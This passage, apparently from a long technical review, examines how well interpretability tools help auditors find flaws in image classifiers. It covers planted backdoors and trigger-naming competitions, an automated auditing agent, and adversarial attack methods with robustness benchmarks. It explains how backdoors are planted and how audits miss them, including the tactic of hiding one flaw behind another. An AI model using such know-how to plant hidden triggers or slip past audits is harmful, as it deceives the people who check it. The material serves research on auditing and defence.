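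They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one network, one visualisation method and only last-layer units, and they acknowledge that other networks may give different results. The test is also better at rejecting pictures than at approving them. If all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would pass the test but still mislead the viewer about what the unit responds to.

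### What one maximum reveals

Geirhos and colleagues show that there is a limit to how far better optimisation or regularisation can solve these problems, because even a perfect visualisation method is limited. Let f be a function from images, with coordinates between 0 and 1, to activations between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation finds the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with both values. The user can then apply any rule to predict f(x) for a new image x.

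A user who learns nothing from the pictures can always guess the midpoint between the lowest and highest values and never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for every rule and every f, another function of the same type has exactly the same visualisation, and the rule is wrong about that function by at least half the range for some image.

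A single-pixel image shows why. Suppose f is 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a white one. One function could stay at 0 until mid-grey and then climb to 1, while another could climb to 1 by mid-grey and stay there. Both reach their minimum at black and their maximum at white, but at mid-grey one is 0 and the other is 1, so any prediction for mid-grey is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. Neural networks can represent both functions exactly, so knowing that f is a neural network does not help. The table shows how much a user would have to know.

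| What the user knows about f | Can the user predict f(x) approximately? | Can the user tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its average loss | No | No |
| It never falls (or never rises) as coordinates increase | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate, L | No | Only if L is small |
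| It is linear, with two or more coordinates | No | No |
| It is linear, with one coordinate | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

It may be surprising that even a linear function can't be recovered from the points where it is highest and lowest. With two coordinates between 0 and 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both lowest at (0, 1) and highest at (1, 0), yet at (1, 1) the first equals 1 and the second equals 0. For the model that told 3s from 7s, the perfect visualisation would be a pattern of black and white pixels that showed the sign of each of the 784 weights but not its size. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make linear functions easier to recover.

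The theorem concerns the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee but does not show that units in trained networks usually behave like the counterexamples. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, but note that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could easily produce. They also found some evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. Across 84 units that people had tried to interpret, people did better when the optimiser's first steps followed a straighter path, though the correlation was modest (−0.36).

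The theorem also requires predictions for every possible input, including images that look like static. This standard is too strict for a user who cares only about photographs, but it is reasonable for a security audit because an attacker is not limited to photographs.

In high dimensions, a picture that maximizes a feature f guarantees little about f's value on other images. Suppose f ranges from 0 to 1 and changes by at most twice the largest change to any coordinate, which is a generous assumption for a deep network. Then f is at least 0.5 for every image within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.25 from the maximum. For 224×224 colour images, that region is at most one part in 10^45,313 of the input space. Photographs are not spread evenly over the space, so the region's share of photographs can differ from its share of the space.

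An attack also doesn't have to push a class's score anywhere near its maximum. A tiny change made the classifier label the panda a "gibbon", and an image that maximises the "gibbon" score doesn't show that so small a change is enough.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that optimisation generally gives "just one extremely positive example". To get more variety, they generate several pictures at once and penalise any that resemble each other. For one neuron, this produced pictures of cats, foxes and cars. The method can introduce irrelevant details, such as eyes, and it still covers only a handful of inputs. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their theorem extends to such sets of pictures, because two simple functions can share several peaks and still differ sharply near them.

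### What people learn from the pictures

People may still learn something useful from pictures that aren't guaranteed to be faithful to the network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on channels of Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

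Ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic visualisations as references and 92% of the time with real photographs, which were included only as a baseline. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with the photographs. A second experiment with 23 participants gave the same ranking, and experts did no better than lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

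This does not contradict the theorem, since people can still predict particular units correctly if the theorem holds. The task was much easier than predicting any activation, because one of the two photographs always came from the top of the channel's range and the other from the bottom. Borowski and colleagues designed it to measure the best performance people could achieve. They justify testing on photographs by arguing that users mostly want to understand how networks handle natural inputs. The experiment therefore leaves out the inputs that matter most in an adversarial audit.

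Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with this kind of task. Using two other networks, they replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which carry little information. Participants should then have had to guess, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on the other, apparently because they could use the weakly activating references to rule out the wrong answer. Some of the 82% in the earlier study may have come from the same shortcut.

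Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. They used sparse autoencoders to find candidate features in six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic visualisation, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it was active in each. In the localizability task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the semanticity task, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored each description by how well it matched the photographs (plausibility) and how well it agreed with other people's descriptions. They analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

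Two of the networks had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which learn from large collections of images, with or without captions, and then serve as the basis for many tasks.

| Network | Localizability (chance = 50) | Plausibility of descriptions (chance = 0.19) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labelled images) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
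| ViT-B (labelled images) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models were harder to interpret than ViT-B, the network of the same size trained on labels. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last in localizability and agreement. An auditor's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have understood a feature.

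More capable networks were not easier to interpret. Localizability had a correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy and −0.54 with accuracy at dividing images into regions. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated. Six networks are too few to establish that, since even a correlation of 0.7 would not be significant. The data are still evidence against the idea that features become clearer as networks improve. Interpretability was correlated with how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the image, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99.

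The heatmaps in this study are saliency maps, so the scores depend partly on whether the heatmaps are faithful. The researchers rescored the clicks with a different heatmap method and got broadly the same ranking of networks.

### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualisation can reply that they never offered it as proof. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that by itself it would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and described it as one building block among others. In their dog example, the first picture suggested a hypothesis, further pictures changed it, and photographs confirmed the revised version. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree, recommending visualisations for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it. They advise combining visualisations with real photographs that activate the same unit, but add that developers can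 also manipulate which photographs activate it.

This reply is convincing when a picture suggests a failure. If a visualisation leads an auditor to suspect that a certain texture will make the network mislabel a dog, the auditor can add the texture to photographs of dogs and run the network. The picture need not be faithful, because the test will show whether the suspicion is right. Researchers can plant flaws in networks to measure how often pictures lead people to them. But when a set of pictures looks normal, the auditor has no comparable test to run, and so cannot use the pictures as evidence that failures are rare or absent.

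## Whether interpretability tools lead people to unknown flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws an ordinary network has, so nobody can count the ones a tool misses. This makes it hard to judge how far to trust a tool when it finds no flaws. To find out how often a tool misses flaws, researchers plant some in a network and check whether the tool exposes them. Denain and Steinhardt (2022) call this a counter-audit in *Auditing Visualizations*.

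Suppose a developer has trained a network to label every photograph that contains a fork as a cicada. One tool might show only that this network differs from normal ones. Another might pick out the affected photographs from a collection, provided some of the photographs contain forks. An auditor who has no such photographs needs a tool that helps them identify forks as the trigger. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, and a tool that has one often lacks the others.

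### Telling an abnormal network from a normal one

Denain and Steinhardt trained 12 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting point, treated these as normal, and compared them with 24 abnormal networks. Some of the abnormal networks had stark anomalies, which usually lowered accuracy on ordinary test photographs. These networks had undergone adversarial training, or were trained on noisy images or on photographs restyled to make texture less useful. The networks with subtle anomalies were six with backdoors, four trained with the class number printed on some images, three each trained without one particular class (such as backpacks), and one trained on photographs with blurred faces.

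The researchers tested four kinds of saliency map and one kind of feature visualisation, the caricature. A caricature of a photograph x is an image x′ computed to maximise the dot product between the activations of x′ and x in a chosen layer. It roughly shows what that layer detects in the photograph.

Let z be the picture that a method produces for the suspect network and a given photograph, and let z₁, …, zₙ be the pictures it produces for the n = 12 normal networks. The anomaly score is

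A = [(1/n) Σᵢ d(z, zᵢ)] / [(2/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{i<j} d(zᵢ, zⱼ)].

The numerator is the average distance from the suspect picture to the normal ones, and the denominator is the average distance between two normal ones. A score well above 1 means the suspect picture stands out. The distance d compares the activations that two pictures produce in a separate network, and it matches human judgements of similarity fairly well. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 photographs and counted a network as detected if its average exceeded that of every normal network. The table shows how many networks each method detected.

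| Method | Noise, restyling or ℓ∞ adversarial training (6 networks) | ℓ2 adversarial training (4) | Backdoor (6) | Printed class number (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

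The methods did best on anomalies that lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, where auditors need them least because the drop is easy to measure without them. They all failed on the networks with a missing class. A network missing the backpack class gets every backpack wrong, so counting errors by class would have exposed the problem immediately.

The counts for backdoors are rough because they depend on which network measures the distance between pictures. With two other networks, the broad pattern stayed the same, but guided backpropagation detected one backdoored network with the first and five with the second. The test also compares pictures by a formula, and a person might notice a detail that the formula ignores. But when Denain and Steinhardt looked at pictures from a normal network and from one trained on images with class numbers printed on them, the two sets seemed very similar.

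### Finding the affected images

In a second test, Denain and Steinhardt gave each method 40 ordinary images and 40 on which the abnormal network behaved oddly, such as photographs containing a backdoor's trigger. They measured the chance that a random image from the second group had a higher anomaly score than a random image from the first. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few images, any result between 40% and 60% could be luck.

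All four saliency methods scored at least 94% on every backdoor and between 76% and 87% on blurred faces. Nearly every result on missing classes was poor. Caricatures had detected all six backdoored networks, but they were much worse than saliency maps at identifying the images with triggers.

Integrated gradients, by contrast, detected only one of the six backdoored networks but scored 94% or more at finding the affected images in all six. The results differed because the detection test used ordinary photographs, on which a backdoored network behaves normally, while the second test used images that already contained the trigger. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has only ordinary photographs, so saliency maps become useful only once someone has an image that sets the backdoor off.

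Even then, saliency maps may not mark the right part of the image. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) pasted small trigger pictures into 100 photographs and used 16 methods to make saliency maps for two backdoored networks. They measured how well each map matched the trigger's position, with a simple edge detector as the baseline, as Adebayo and colleagues had. Occlusion, which covers one part of the image after another and records how the score changes, was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

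In an earlier test, *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) applied seven methods to 36 backdoored classifiers, and most of the methods failed to locate the triggers. These results are compatible with the high scores above, because a saliency map can change a great deal when a trigger appears and still outline the trigger no better than an edge detector would.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, reports that examples of the trigger made a similar difference in language models. Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples with and without the trigger could usually detect from a model's activations whether its backdoor was active. Sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels, revealed no feature tied to the planted trigger. This result comes from a single backdoored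 model, so it shows only that such features can be hard to find.

### Naming the trigger

Casper and colleagues' main experiment asked whether tools could help people identify a trigger they had never seen. They planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50, four of each type:

- A patch backdoor responds to a small picture pasted anywhere in the image. A smiley emoji, for example, produces the label "bullfrog".
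- Style backdoors respond when the whole photograph takes on a certain look, such as jaguar fur or wood grain.
- With a natural-feature backdoor, the trigger is an ordinary object that happens to be in the picture. This is the type in which a fork produces "cicada".

The researchers planted the triggers by briefly retraining the network on ImageNet after altering one image in 3,000 for each patch or style trigger and relabelling about one in 1,500 for each natural feature. The network's accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. The patch and style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of images, and the natural features on 31% to 43%.

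They then tested nine feature synthesis methods, which compute an image that makes the network give a chosen label, without needing photographs of the trigger. Four were versions of feature visualisation. Another, TABOR, is designed to reconstruct a trigger and penalises large or scattered ones. The adversarial patch method optimises the pixels of a small picture so that it changes the label wherever someone pastes it, but people often find the resulting pictures hard to describe.

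Robust feature-level adversaries address this problem with an image generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The generator draws a patch, and a program pastes it into many photographs at random sizes and positions. To make the target label more likely, the program then adjusts the activations inside the generator instead of editing the pixels directly, and the generator redraws the patch. After many rounds, the patch fools the classifier and usually still contains something a person can recognise. Casper and colleagues also introduced a version that retrains the generator so it can produce any number of different patches.

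The researchers showed the pictures from each of the nine methods to a different group of 100 people, and the pictures from all nine together to another 100, for a total of 1,000 participants. For each backdoor, participants saw ten pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. With the best method, participants chose correctly 49% of the time. If they picked at random whenever they did not recognise the trigger, they recognised it in about 42% of cases.

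The best methods included both kinds of robust feature-level adversary, one type of feature visualisation and a method called SNAFUE. TABOR and the most common type of feature visualisation showed little sign of working. Combining all nine methods gave no statistically significant improvement over the best one. No method succeeded with the style triggers.

The task was easier than a real audit in two ways. First, the researchers knew which label each backdoor produced and aimed every method at that label, whereas an auditor of an ImageNet classifier would have 1,000 labels to investigate. Second, participants only had to recognise the right answer in a list. Someone who sees a blurred shape with prongs may choose "fork" from eight options but be unable to name it without the list.

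### Copy/paste attacks

SNAFUE, the other new method in the study, looks for ordinary photographs that have the same effect as a synthetic patch. This gives the auditor something easier to describe, and shows that the failure does not depend on hidden patterns in a computed image. Inserting one natural picture into another to change the label is a copy/paste attack. The method has four steps:

1. Compute ten robust feature-level adversaries for the target label.
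2. Record the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer for each of these and for 265,457 small natural images.
3. Select the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of the synthetic patches. Leave out any for which the target is already among the classifier's ten most likely labels.
4. Paste each one into 50 photographs of the source class at random positions, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target label the most.

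Casper and colleagues knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks, all of which had required a person to interpret pictures and try out ideas. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine without human help. The researchers then ran it on a ResNet-18 for 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tended to confuse. For about a fifth of the pairs, the best patch made the network assign the target label to at least half of the photographs.

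Nobody had planted these flaws. Adding a cat to the image made the network label envelopes as cartons, and adding a young child made it label a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. The researchers attribute both errors to biases in the training photographs. Other cases were stranger, such as red cars that led to the label "fiddler crab".

The attacks were much weaker between unrelated classes. When Casper and colleagues tried to make the network classify clothing as vehicles or traffic signs, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs, although the synthetic patches usually did. A search restricted to natural pictures can therefore find almost no successful attacks for a pair of classes that an attacker could easily exploit with a synthetic patch.

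### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues then opened the same backdoored network to other researchers in a competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition offered $4,000 for the method that best helped people identify the 12 known triggers, provided that their success rate exceeded 49%. Entrants could also try to name four secret triggers, all natural features.

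Yun and colleagues set a new record, above 49%, by extending the version of robust feature-level adversaries that retrains the generator. They also compared the backdoored network's mistakes with those of a clean one. A backdoor can make a network confuse the target class with classes that resemble the trigger, so changes in its mistakes are a clue to what the trigger looks like.

The second-place entry, FEUD, computed a patch, used one model to describe it in words, and used an image generator to redraw it more realistically. Its results for the 12 triggers, listed by Reese and colleagues, average 45%, which is below the old record. Participants identified the clownfish 92% of the time but the apple only 3%. Guessing would give 12.5%, so the apple pictures must have steered people away from the right answer. The average for the four style triggers was exactly 12.5%.

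Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, came third with a method that tests words instead of drawing pictures. It uses CLIP, a model trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. The researchers learn a linear map, h, that converts CLIP's numbers for a photograph into the classifier's activations for the same photograph in its second-to-last layer. They can then feed in text. If t is CLIP's list of numbers for a word such as "fork", then h(t) is the direction in the classifier's activations that should correspond to forks. The sensitivity of class k to forks is

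S = w_k · h(t),

where w_k is the list of weights that turns those activations into the score for class k. After h has been learned, testing a new word requires no images and almost no computing.

For the competition, Nicolson ranked words by how much more sensitive the backdoored network was to them than an unmodified network was. The table shows each entry's guesses for the secret triggers.

| Entry | Trigger for "lawn mower" (spoon) | Trigger for "drum" (carrot) | Trigger for "coho salmon" (chair) | Trigger for "punching bag" (potted plant) |
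|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Two entries named all four secret triggers without a list to choose from. This is the best evidence so far that such tools can lead people to a flaw they did not know about. The triggers were also fairly weak, changing the label on only 18% to 40% of images.

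However, both successful methods used a clean network for comparison, which an auditor of a new classifier may not have. Without one, a tool has to separate the planted trigger from everything else the network associates with the class. SNAFUE's guess of boxing gloves for "punching bag" shows the difficulty, because a normal network could easily have learned that association from its training photographs. In Prototype Generation, a form of feature visualisation, maximising the class score tended to bring out the natural features of the class and hide the trigger.

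Nicolson and colleagues also tried their method on chest X-rays. They removed every patient who had a collapsed lung but no medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so that a network could learn to recognise the device instead of the disease. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by how sensitive the network's "collapsed lung" class was to each one. Of the top 50, 44 mentioned devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the full data. This flaw is closer to what goes wrong in practice than a fork that produces the label "cicada", and a doctor who read the 44 sentences would probably have noticed it without a second network for comparison.

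### Automated auditors

Testing words and pictures one at a time takes human effort, but language models can now do much of this work. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, present SAIA, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given a classifier and a class such as "vase", the agent proposes an attribute that might affect the score, generates or edits images to vary that attribute, and examines the results. To test its conclusion, it then generates one group of images that should score high if the conclusion is right and another that should score low. If the two groups' scores are too close, it starts another round. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

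Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 systems they had built with known weaknesses. Each system combines an object detector with a second model that checks for an attribute, and lowers the score when the attribute is missing. For example, one bird detector gives a full score only when the bird is on a beach. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether SAIA's description or one from a simpler method was closer to the truth. For systems that relied strongly on the attribute, GPT-4 chose SAIA's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no advantage.

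SAIA also clearly outperformed the simpler methods on a measure of how well its descriptions predicted the scores of newly generated images. This result is less impressive because the agent uses nearly the same measure to decide whether to keep working. Only one of the simpler methods had such feedback, which it used to pick the best of ten independent attempts.

Ten further systems each had two weaknesses. When the full score required both attributes, SAIA identified both in four out of five systems. When either attribute was enough, it identified both in only one out of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. This is a concern for auditors because a developer could leave one obvious flaw in a network to draw attention away from a second.

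SAIA also did worse on weaknesses that contradict common associations, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man is wearing the apron. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's learned associations limit which hypotheses it tests. This limitation matters more in a security audit than in a search for ordinary bias, because a backdoor's trigger can be arbitrary.

SAIA found previously unreported dependencies in widely used models. CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and the object detector YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. YOLOv8's reliance on crosswalks could matter a great deal when a car approaches someone crossing elsewhere.

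### Whether planted flaws are a fair test

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a backdoor tends to create an especially strong link between the trigger and the label, so finding it could be much easier than real debugging. Reese and colleagues similarly describe natural weaknesses in language models as generally harder to detect than planted ones. If so, even the two perfect results in the competition may be weak evidence of how well the same methods would work on an ordinary network.

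Denain and Steinhardt accept this but draw a different lesson from it. They deliberately made their tests easy. Their normal networks were almost identical, which should make an abnormal one stand out, and they created half of their backdoors by altering 30% to 50% of the training data. They argue that failing such a test is strong evidence that a method is not sensitive enough, though passing it shows little.

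Casper and colleagues are more cautious, and doubt how far a failure on their benchmark counts against a tool. Their doubt is reasonable, because planted flaws are in some ways harder to find than natural ones. People can guess that a network might confuse cows with grass, but not that a carrot would make it answer "drum". A weak trigger also has to compete with all the natural features of its class. A tool could therefore miss a planted carrot and still be good at finding biases that come from the training data, as SNAFUE was.

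The failures on style triggers are the hardest to dismiss because that is where the researchers gave the tools the most help. Most of these triggers worked on nearly every image, the methods had the target label, and the correct answer was on the list, yet nobody recovered the triggers reliably. The same methods seem very unlikely to find a style trigger in a real audit, where all of that help is missing.

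For other flaws, the miss rate gives a rough idea of how much an auditor learns from finding nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a network contains a flaw like Casper and colleagues' backdoors. The auditor's tool would expose such a flaw 42% of the time, as in the 2023 survey, and never gives a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to 37%. The chance falls by less if natural flaws are harder to find than the backdoors.

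These figures apply only to flaws that a person could name. Casper and colleagues chose visible triggers because they were testing tools meant for human use. The change that made a classifier label a panda a "gibbon" doesn't look like anything, so a person has no word to test and no object to recognise in a picture.

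## Searching for attacks, and what robust accuracy measures

Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient to calculate a change that made a network label a panda a "gibbon". A forward pass runs the network on an image and gives a score for each class. A backward pass then works through the same layers in reverse and gives the gradient of the loss in all n coordinates at once, using about as much computation as another forward pass.

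Random testing doesn't use the gradient, so in the earlier example random steps of length 1 had almost no chance of crossing the flat boundary half a unit away. One backward pass gives the direction straight toward that boundary.

### Following the gradient

Close to an image x, the loss L is nearly linear. If g is its gradient at x, a small change δ raises the loss by about g·δ. An ℓ∞ budget ε lets each coordinate move by up to ε, so the best choice is to move every coordinate by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

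x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack used in the panda example. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step is εg/‖g‖₂, which puts most of the change into the coordinates with the largest gradients.

A linear classifier for three-pixel pictures shows the effect. Its weights are w = (0.5, −0.2, 0.3), its constant is b = −0.2, and a positive score means "cat". A cat picture x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) scores 0.30 − 0.08 + 0.06 − 0.20 = 0.08. The loss rises as this score falls, so with ε = 0.1 the attack lowers the first and third pixels by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The new picture, (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), scores −0.02, so the label changes. The score dropped by 0.1, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (ε‖w‖₁).

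Suppose there are 150,528 weights, each of size 0.01, and the budget is 4/255. The attack then lowers the score by 23.6. If each coordinate instead moved up or down at random by the same amount, the contributions would mostly cancel and the score would typically change by only 0.06.

Deep networks are not linear, so projected gradient descent computes a new gradient before each small step:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t))).

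Here α is the step size, and Π moves any coordinate that has left the budget, or the valid range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a coordinate that starts at 0.50 can rise to 0.53 in three steps. A fourth step upwards has no effect, but the coordinate can come back down if the gradient changes sign. The search can get stuck where every small step lowers the loss, so attackers often repeat it from several random starting points within the budget.

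In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measure how much computation an attack uses by counting forward and backward passes. An attack with 500 steps takes 1,000 passes per image.

### Searching with queries alone

An attacker who cannot compute gradients does not have to estimate them one coordinate at a time. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, showed that a much cruder search is enough. Their attack, SimBA, needs only the network's confidence in the correct label:

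1. Pick a random coordinate that the attack has not yet tried.
2. Raise it by 0.2 and query the network. Keep the change if the confidence falls.
3. Otherwise, lower the coordinate by 0.2 from its original value and query again. Keep this change if the confidence falls, and leave the coordinate alone if it does not.
4. Repeat until the label changes.

SimBA chooses directions at random, as a random test does, but it keeps the steps that lower the classifier's confidence, so their effects add up. Such steps are common. On a sample ImageNet photograph, raising or lowering a random coordinate reduced a ResNet-50's confidence in 73% of cases. When Guo and colleagues instead added or subtracted broad, low-frequency waves of light and dark, confidence fell in 98% of cases.

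Score-based attacks like SimBA use the classifier's confidences, while decision-based attacks use only the label. A decision-based attacker cannot tell whether a small step helped until the label changes. One such attack, the boundary attack, therefore starts from an image that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original, staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The table gives the results Guo and colleagues collected for ImageNet networks.

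| Attack | What the attacker sees | Average queries | Average ℓ2 size of the change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | Label | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% |
| Opt-attack | Label | 71,100 | 6.98 | 100% |
| Low-frequency boundary attack | Label | 30,000 | 6.34 | 100% |
| QL-attack | Scores | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits-TD | Scores | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA | Scores | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
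| SimBA, low-frequency waves | Scores | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

The two boundary attacks start from a misclassified image and only have to move it closer to the original, so their 100% success rates mean little. The size of the change is more informative. SimBA's average change is smaller in ℓ2 norm than the 6.1 produced by moving every coordinate by 4/255. But SimBA moves each coordinate it alters by 0.2, or 51/255, so none of its changes would count under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

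Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of labels with confidence scores. They tried to remove the top three labels from each of 50 images and succeeded for about 70% within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50 at the time. After the attack, the service labelled one picture of camera equipment "weapon" and "gun".

### Why a small subspace is enough

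In *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) try to explain why such searches need so few queries. They say SimBA succeeds over 98% of the time by changing as few as 1,665 of about 150,000 coordinates, but 1,665 is the average number of queries in Guo and colleagues' results. SimBA uses one or two queries per coordinate, so on average it tried at most about 1% of the coordinates and changed even fewer. T steps of 0.2 in different coordinates produce a change of length 0.2√T, so a length of 3.98 corresponds to about 400 coordinates, which supports their case more strongly than the figure they cite.

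Suppose an attacker may change an image only within a random k-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. The attacker can then use only the part of the gradient that lies in that subspace, which has about √(k/n) of the gradient's full length. If the decision boundary is flat, the attacker therefore needs a change about √(n/k) times as long as the shortest change possible without the restriction.

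If k is 1% of n, the change must be ten times as long. In the earlier half-space example, where a network misread 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, the nearest error was 0.23 away. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions would need a change of about 2.3, while the noise is typically 38.8 long for a 224×224 image. An attacker limited to a single random direction would need a change of about 90, which would ruin the picture.

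Dohmatob and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers and extend it to curved boundaries, provided the gradient is not too weak and does not turn too quickly as the image changes. The choice of subspace matters, because a subspace perpendicular to the gradient may contain no attack. Attackers can do better than a random subspace if the gradients of many images point in similar directions, because a subspace built from those shared directions contains much more of each gradient. When that subspace has only one dimension, it gives a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools the network on many images.

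### An upper bound

Researchers summarise attack results as robust accuracy. Let d*(x) be the distance from a test image x to the nearest error, counted as zero if the network gets x wrong. The true robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images with d*(x) > ε. Any error an attack finds may be further away than the nearest one, so the attack cannot measure d*(x). The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy on these test images, and a better attack can only lower the measured value.

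Combining attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and two attacks each fool it on 300 of those. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. If both attacks succeed on 200 of the same images, together they fool the network on 400, and the robust accuracy is 50%.

A robust accuracy score can be interpreted only if the perturbation budget, norm and set of attacks are known. Its precision also depends on the number of test images. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 per network, so a score near 50% could differ by about three percentage points from the score on a very large test set. That margin does not account for errors that the attacks missed.

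### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Developers used to choose their own attacks and settings, and a poorly tuned attack makes a defence look strong. Croce and Hein proposed a fixed set, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It has four parts, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

- APGD-CE is projected gradient descent with a step size that adjusts automatically. It raises the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.
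- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search with a loss built from a ratio of differences between scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. It aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong labels.
- Square Attack needs no gradients. It alters random square patches, keeps the alterations that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

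On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong label. On ImageNet, they cover fewer than 1% of the 999 wrong labels.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that in all but one case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original developers had, often by more than ten points. Square Attack also serves as a partial check for gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients don't lead an attacker to them. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) presents a form of adversarial training that uses less compute. It reports that FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples on its networks that the two APGD attacks had missed, and takes this as a sign that masking was absent.

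The RobustBench leaderboard ranks defended classifiers using AutoAttack, and also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence. Before the leaderboard existed, researchers commonly tested new attacks on the same few public models, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, warns that some attacks may have become too specialised to those models.

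In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 65.87%. An undefended network that labelled 94.78% of clean images correctly had a robust accuracy of 0.00%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leading scores as of July 2026. All four leading entries come from one 2024 project, MeanSparse, and the leaderboard has no newer entries, so it doesn't include any later progress.

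| Images and budget | Highest robust accuracy | Same network on clean images | Best undefended network on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
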